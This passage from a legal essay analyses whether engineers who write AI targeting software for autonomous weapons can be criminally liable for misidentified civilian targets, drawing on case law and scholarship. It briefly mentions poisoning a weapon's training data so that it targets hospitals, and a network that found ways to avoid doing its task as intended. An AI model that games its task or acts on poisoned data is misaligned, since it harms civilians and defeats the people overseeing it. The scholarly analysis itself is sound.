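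The more recent Dutch case of Frans van Anraat is in some ways closer to the arms trade. Van Anraat, a businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has peaceful uses in inks and dyes, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent. In 2007 the appeal court found that he knew that the chemical was for poison gas and that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. It raised his sentence to 17 years, which the Supreme Court reduced to 16 and a half in 2009.

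In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), an American civil suit about the same chemical and customer, the plaintiffs alleged that a manufacturer had sold thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's government, which used it to gas Kurds. The appeal court applied a purpose standard and upheld the dismissal of the claim because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the company meant to facilitate the attacks. The two cases also differed in their evidence and procedure, but their different outcomes suggest how much the standard can matter to a supplier.

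An engineer who writes targeting code knowing of the buyer's criminal plan closely resembles the suppliers, because in each case a human customer wants to commit the crime and the product does what that customer wants. The resemblance is weaker if the engineer writes general-purpose recognition software that passes through several companies to unknown buyers. The comparison fails if the engineer knows only that the program has a certain error rate. Tesch's gas killed people because it worked, whereas the weapon hits the bus because the program does not work as the commander expects, and the engineer has no customer who intends a crime.

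### The four variants

The table shows how each standard applies to the engineer's state of mind if the prosecutor can prove the other elements, except where the commander has committed no crime for the engineer to assist.

| Variant | Principal: intent and knowledge (ICC) | Principal: recklessness (ICTY) | Aider: purpose (ICC) | Aider: knowledge (customary law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Met | Met | No crime to assist | No crime to assist |
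| Known plan | Aiding is the better charge | Aiding is the better charge | Disputed | Met |
| Known error rate | Not met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
| Missing test | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The last row assumes that the engineer failed to think about dust. If the engineer had instead suspected a fault and skipped the test to avoid confirming it, a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt might convict.

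### Near-certainty about a fleet

The entries for the known error rate may seem too lenient, because over a long war the engineer can be almost certain that the program will mislabel at least one bus. The chance of at least one wrong label passes 50 per cent at 23 independent encounters with buses in dust, reaches about 95 per cent at 100, and exceeds 99 per cent at 152. An army with 50 of these weapons, each encountering 20 buses in dust, should expect about 30 wrong labels.

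These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent of one another. Suppose one region in ten has a fine red dust in which the program mislabels 30 of every 100 buses, and it mislabels none elsewhere. Tests spread evenly over the regions would still show 3 errors in 100. But if the whole war takes place in one region, and the engineer cannot tell which, the chance of at least one error in 100 encounters is about 10 per cent instead of 95. An engineer who has seen only the average does not know which figure is right. Greipl distinguishes a system's reliability, which is how well it performs under stated conditions, from its predictability, which is how precisely people can anticipate its effects. The engineer may learn a good deal about reliability from test results but little about predictability.

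If the errors are independent and the engineer knows it, however, not knowing which bus the weapon will hit is no defence. Someone who plants a bomb in a station need not know who will be standing near it to be guilty. But a carmaker can be practically certain that some of its cars will kill pedestrians, and nobody concludes that it knowingly kills them. This is partly because society accepts the risk of driving, and an engineer could argue that the law of armed conflict likewise tolerates some honest mistakes.

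The more basic difficulty is that the engineer is nearly certain that an error will occur, and an error is not by itself a crime. If every commander honestly and reasonably believes that the weapon will hit trucks, more encounters will lead to more accidents but not to criminal intent, so an engineer who foresees those accidents still does not know of any crime.

The numbers matter more where recklessness is enough. They help show how serious a risk the engineer accepted, and a prosecutor could use them to charge the engineer as a principal if the court also accepts that someone so far from the launch can direct an attack. They could also matter if commanders who have seen the test report keep launching the weapon over roads full of buses. An engineer who learns of this and keeps supplying the program may, on the ICTY's approach, be knowingly assisting a crime. In that case, the most useful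 evidence would be the incident reports and complaints that reached the engineer, because they would show what the engineer knew about both the commanders and the program.

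## Other forms of liability, and whether there is a gap

A charge of aiding a war crime is hard to apply to most developers because it depends on someone else's crime and on what the developer knew about it. A prosecutor can consider several other charges under the Rome Statute, some of which treat the developer as a principal.

### Committing the crime directly or through another person

To commit a crime directly, a person must carry out its physical elements with the required state of mind. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's weapon so that the weapon mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. If corrupting the data counts as an attack, the specialist has used the weapon much as a gunman uses a rifle. An engineer who writes a fault into the recognition program so that the weapon attacks buses has done much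 the same thing. The engineer's case is harder in one respect, because Coco's specialist acts during the war and the engineer finished work two years before it began.

Another charge may avoid this problem, because Article 25(3)(a) also covers committing a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The other person can therefore be an innocent agent, like a nurse who gives an injection without knowing that a doctor has poisoned it. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, would apply this to a programmer who makes a weapon target civilians and leaves it to be launched by a commander who doesn't know. Winter takes a similar view, and points out that no operator could be familiar with the millions of lines of code in such a weapon.

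Some scholars treat the weapon as the innocent agent. Coco objects that an AI system is not a person, and that the developer does not use it "like an instrument" because it actually is an instrument. On this view, a developer who sabotages the weapon commits the crime directly. Coco adds that the choice between the two views matters little in practice, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

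Coco seems right about the word "person", but the choice may matter more for work done in peacetime. If the commander is the innocent agent, the attack is the launch, which happens during the war, so the prosecutor need not argue that writing code two years earlier was itself an attack. The prosecutor would instead have to show that the engineer controlled the commander's act. The engineer deceived the commander about what the weapon would hit but did not decide whether or when to launch it, and a court might well find that this was not enough control. According to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system by May 2025, so judges had not had to decide the point.

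The ICC could not easily use either charge against an engineer who knows about the 3 in 100 and hides it from the army. Treating the commander as an innocent agent removes the need for a guilty principal, but the engineer must still intend an attack on civilians, and this engineer does not. A court that accepts recklessness might convict, and this is probably the prosecution's best route.

### Joining a criminal plan

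Joint commission covers people who divide the work of a crime among themselves. As Coco summarises the ICC's case law, they must share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, and each must make a contribution without which the plan would fail. Each must also have the state of mind that the crime requires. Coco imagines three people deliberately working together: a data analyst who conceals a targeting system's false positives, a software engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike.

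In the bus case, this could apply where the engineer knows of the plan, but only if the engineer also joins it. Even then, the engineer's contribution might not be essential. If the buyer could have bought a similar program from a rival, or shelled the road instead, the defence would argue that the attack would have gone ahead anyway.

Article 25(3)(d) is better suited to a supplier who knows of the plan and is indifferent to it. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. An engineer who knows this but cares only about being paid could therefore be liable under this provision, even if not for aiding. Coco applies it to a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client means to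 use it for crimes.

In 2014 the ICC's trial judges convicted Germain Katanga under this provision of crimes that included attacking civilians, largely because he had helped to arm the militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. Katanga was a local leader who dealt with the attackers during a war, so his case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a distant engineer. But it confirms that someone who helps to arm a group can be guilty on the basis of knowledge.

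Article 25(3)(d) requires several humans who share a criminal purpose. A commander who decides alone to attack civilians does not meet this requirement, and neither does an army that deploys the weapon in good faith. The article therefore creates no additional liability for developers if the only problem is the program's error rate.

An engineering manager could also be liable as a superior under Article 28, for example if the manager learned that someone on the team was sabotaging the program and did nothing. But this requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and Coco doubts that a weapon can count as a subordinate.

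### Winter's joint criminal enterprise

Winter thinks that sabotage and aiding will rarely supply a case against developers, and proposes to use joint criminal enterprise instead. The ICTY's appeal judges set out this doctrine in their 1999 *Tadić* judgment to deal with crimes that groups commit together. Its extended form makes a participant in a criminal plan liable for a further crime that another participant commits outside the plan. Winter breaks it down into five criteria:

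1. The accused shared a common criminal purpose with the others.
2. One of the others committed a crime outside that purpose.
3. That crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the purpose.
4. The accused was aware that the crime might result.
5. The accused acted to further the purpose.

The doctrine would appeal to a prosecutor mainly because its fourth criterion requires awareness that a crime is possible, which is much easier to prove than intent. The fifth criterion is not demanding either. Under the case law Winter follows, the contribution must be significant, but it need not be essential or unlawful in itself, so writing ordinary code can qualify.

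In Winter's view, what programmers could foresee depends on where they work. Those in the armed forces are likely to know what the weapon is for, so Winter would have courts presume that they foresee violations. Winter would presume the opposite for commercial programmers, whose software may end up in products they have never heard of. Winter would make no presumption either way for defence contractors, because some work alongside the military staff they supply and others barely deal with them. The type of work matters too, since someone who wrote targeting code is far more likely to know its weaknesses than someone who wrote software for monitoring fuel. The engineer in the bus case is probably a contractor who wrote targeting code, so a court would have to look closely at what the engineer knew about the buyer.

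The first problem is the common purpose, which Winter accepts must be criminal from the start; a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. But Winter expects military programmers to share the purpose of preparing to fight an enemy, which is normally lawful. Building a program to recognise trucks is not a criminal plan, even if everyone involved knows that it makes mistakes. Winter also suggests an unlawful invasion as the common purpose. However, the ICTY's statute did not include aggression, and the Rome Statute reserves that crime for people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action.

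Coco objects that, as with aiding, someone must still have committed the crime outside the plan. Winter concedes that the prosecutor must first prove the commander's guilt, but also writes that a violation would suffice "whether by design or by accident". These statements are hard to reconcile if "by accident" means that the commander had no guilty mind.

The doctrine also has weak legal standing. Coco notes that the ICC's judges have avoided it, that judges at Cambodia's war crimes tribunal questioned in 2010 whether its extended form was part of customary law, and that few states are likely to have written it into their statutes.

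The low mental threshold may also be unfair. Winter defends it partly by arguing that aiding is the more serious charge, but the ICTY took the opposite view. It treated members of a joint criminal enterprise as having committed the crime, and in *Vasiljević* (2004) its appeal judges cut a sentence from 20 years to 15 after finding that the accused had only aided. A developer could therefore receive a more serious conviction on weaker proof.

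The extended form would make a difference in a narrower set of cases. Suppose an engineer knows that an army means to drive villagers from their homes and adapts the weapon to help, and a commander then uses it to kill those who stay. If the engineer foresaw the killings, he or she could be liable for them as well as for the expulsions. But the doctrine applies here because the engineer had already joined a criminal plan, and it does not cover an engineer who knew only the weapon's error rate or failed to run a test.

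Winter's most useful suggestion is that weapons carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and that states and companies keep lists of everyone who worked on the software. These records would help a prosecutor or a wrongly accused engineer whatever the charge, so the suggestion does not depend on the doctrine.

### Whether the remaining cases are a gap

At the ICC, these charges still do not cover an engineer who hides a known error rate, one who discloses it or one who never ran the test. Justice in Conflict describes an accountability gap as a situation in which serious violations occur but no human meets the legal threshold for guilt. Not every such case is troubling. An engineer who measures the error rate honestly and reports it to the army has arguably done what anyone would want, and the law is not defective for failing to convict them.

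Human Rights Watch found significant hurdles to personal accountability in criminal and civil law, and treats this accountability gap as a reason to prohibit the weapons. McDougall lists reasons people give for insisting on accountability, including that it deters violations and that victims have a right to a remedy.

Others deny that there is a gap. McDougall quotes a later argument by McFarland that it is already illegal to attack with a weapon if no precautions can ensure that it strikes only lawful targets. McDougall replies that the law does not require perfection, so a commander could lawfully launch a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody predicted. Learning systems do sometimes surprise the people who train them. McDougall mentions a network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial images into street maps and back, but that found ways to avoid doing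 the task as intended. McFarland's argument is also limited because an attack can be illegal without being a war crime.

McDougall nevertheless thinks that states should not decide whether to ban the weapons on the basis of the gap. Criminal law usually follows prohibitions that states have accepted elsewhere, and every war crime in the Rome Statute that concerns a specific weapon rests on an earlier prohibition. The argument from the gap would also require a ban on human soldiers, since they too kill civilians in circumstances where nobody is criminally responsible. McDougall argues that states can amend the criminal law if they want someone to answer for such deaths, but that they must first decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains after everyone has taken due care.

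This is a good answer to anyone who argues for a ban solely because of the gap. The claim that states could simply close the gap by amendment is less convincing. McDougall admits that agreement may be exceedingly difficult, and an amendment that made a blameless person liable would not make that person blameworthy. McFarland and McCormack had suggested extending the nexus requirement to cover preparatory work and clarifying the mental element for developers, but McDougall points out that neither change would supply the missing principal.

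Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, compares the weapons with soldiers. A soldier's honest mistake is not a war crime either, so Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. Heller expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

Bo replies in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an existing accountability gap is no reason to accept one as inevitable. Bo asks whether people too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the process of choosing targets, and warns that AI adds layers of decisions in which mistakes can arise. Bo also objects to comparing weapons with soldiers, partly because statistics on soldiers' errors are lacking.

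Heller's baseline is fair to the commander, who can make the same honest mistake with an autonomous weapon as with binoculars, but it fits developers less well. A soldier's mistake is usually a surprise, whereas an engineer may have had a test report two years earlier showing that the weapon was likely to make the mistake, and time to correct it. A closer comparison is with an officer who sends out soldiers knowing that they are bad at recognising vehicles. That officer would not usually be guilty of a war crime either, so Heller's point partly holds, but it is reasonable to think that both the officer and the developer should be held accountable in some way.

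### Negligence and strict liability

Lowering the mental threshold would be the most direct way to make the engineer who never tested in dust liable. Coco suggests that including negligence could make people accountable for taking too little care in designing or deploying these weapons. Others would create an offence for a particular official. As McDougall reports, Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for objectively foreseeable failures in its review. Neha Jain's proposal instead concerns the commander who authorises its use, who would be liable for running a serious and unjustified risk that he or she ought to have noticed. Neither proposal is about engineers, but a legislator could apply Jain's standard to testing.

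Strict liability goes further and does not require fault. Coco describes Christine Carpenter's suggestion that it could apply to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, depending on the size of the risk, whether reasonable care can eliminate it and how uncommon the activity is. Hin-Yan Liu would make it a crime to introduce autonomous weapons to the battlefield at all, by analogy with the rules against using child soldiers. McDougall observes that this would in effect ban the weapons.

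The main objection is that punishment requires personal guilt. Crootof argues that it would be morally wrong to convict anyone of a weapon's unpredictable act when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. McDougall reports the related worry that a new offence would create scapegoats. Crootof adds that lethal accidents are so common in war that if negligence were enough, every commander would be a war criminal. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not last long, because it is hard to explain why the same carelessness with another weapon should go unpunished.

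This objection seems decisive against strict criminal liability, since an engineer could do everything right and still go to prison. It is weaker against liability for gross negligence in testing. Commanders often have to decide quickly and under fire, but an engineer may have months to anticipate problems such as dust. Many national laws also punish people whose gross carelessness at work kills someone. Crootof mentions a precedent from war, a German captain whom a court in Leipzig convicted in 1921 of causing death through culpable negligence, and notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognize negligent war crimes.

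States could create a separate, lesser offence of grossly careless testing that covers every kind of weapon. This would address much of Crootof's concern without labelling the engineer as someone who attacked civilians.

### Making the state pay

Crootof would leave the criminal law as it is and make states pay. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone is also guilty of a war crime. For autonomous weapons the liability would be strict, so the families of the bus passengers would not have to trace the error through the company's code or prove that anyone had been careless. Crootof argues that states have enough money to compensate victims and are best placed to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, and that existing law already makes a state responsible for what its weapons do.

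Crootof's example is Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. The crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat, and all 290 people on board died. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, and might welcome a form of liability that separated payment from blame.

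That is plausible, though the same episode suggests that a state may prefer to pay without accepting that it has to. The proposal also leaves a gap, because a war tort requires a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and honestly mistook the bus for a truck, the attack may not have violated the law. Crootof cites a broader idea from Michael Reisman, who would compensate civilians whether or not the attack was unlawful. Either scheme would help the families more than a trial of the engineer would, but it would not punish an engineer who hid the test results. Still, a state that expected to pay would have a good reason to demand those results before buying the weapon.

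### What states have agreed

The group of experts meeting under the UN weapons convention has mentioned development only in general terms. In a 2018 text that McDougall quotes, it agreed that states must ensure accountability for "developing, deploying and using" new weapons in accordance with applicable international law, and that they should consider human responsibility across a weapon's life cycle. Coco cites a negotiating draft of 18 December 2025 alongside the group's earlier principle that humans must remain responsible.

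The word "developing" in the 2018 passage supports the view that responsibility begins before a weapon reaches the battlefield. But the passage's reference to applicable law does not change the elements of any crime. The only means of ensuring accountability it mentions is a responsible chain of human command and control, and an engineer at a private company is normally outside that chain.
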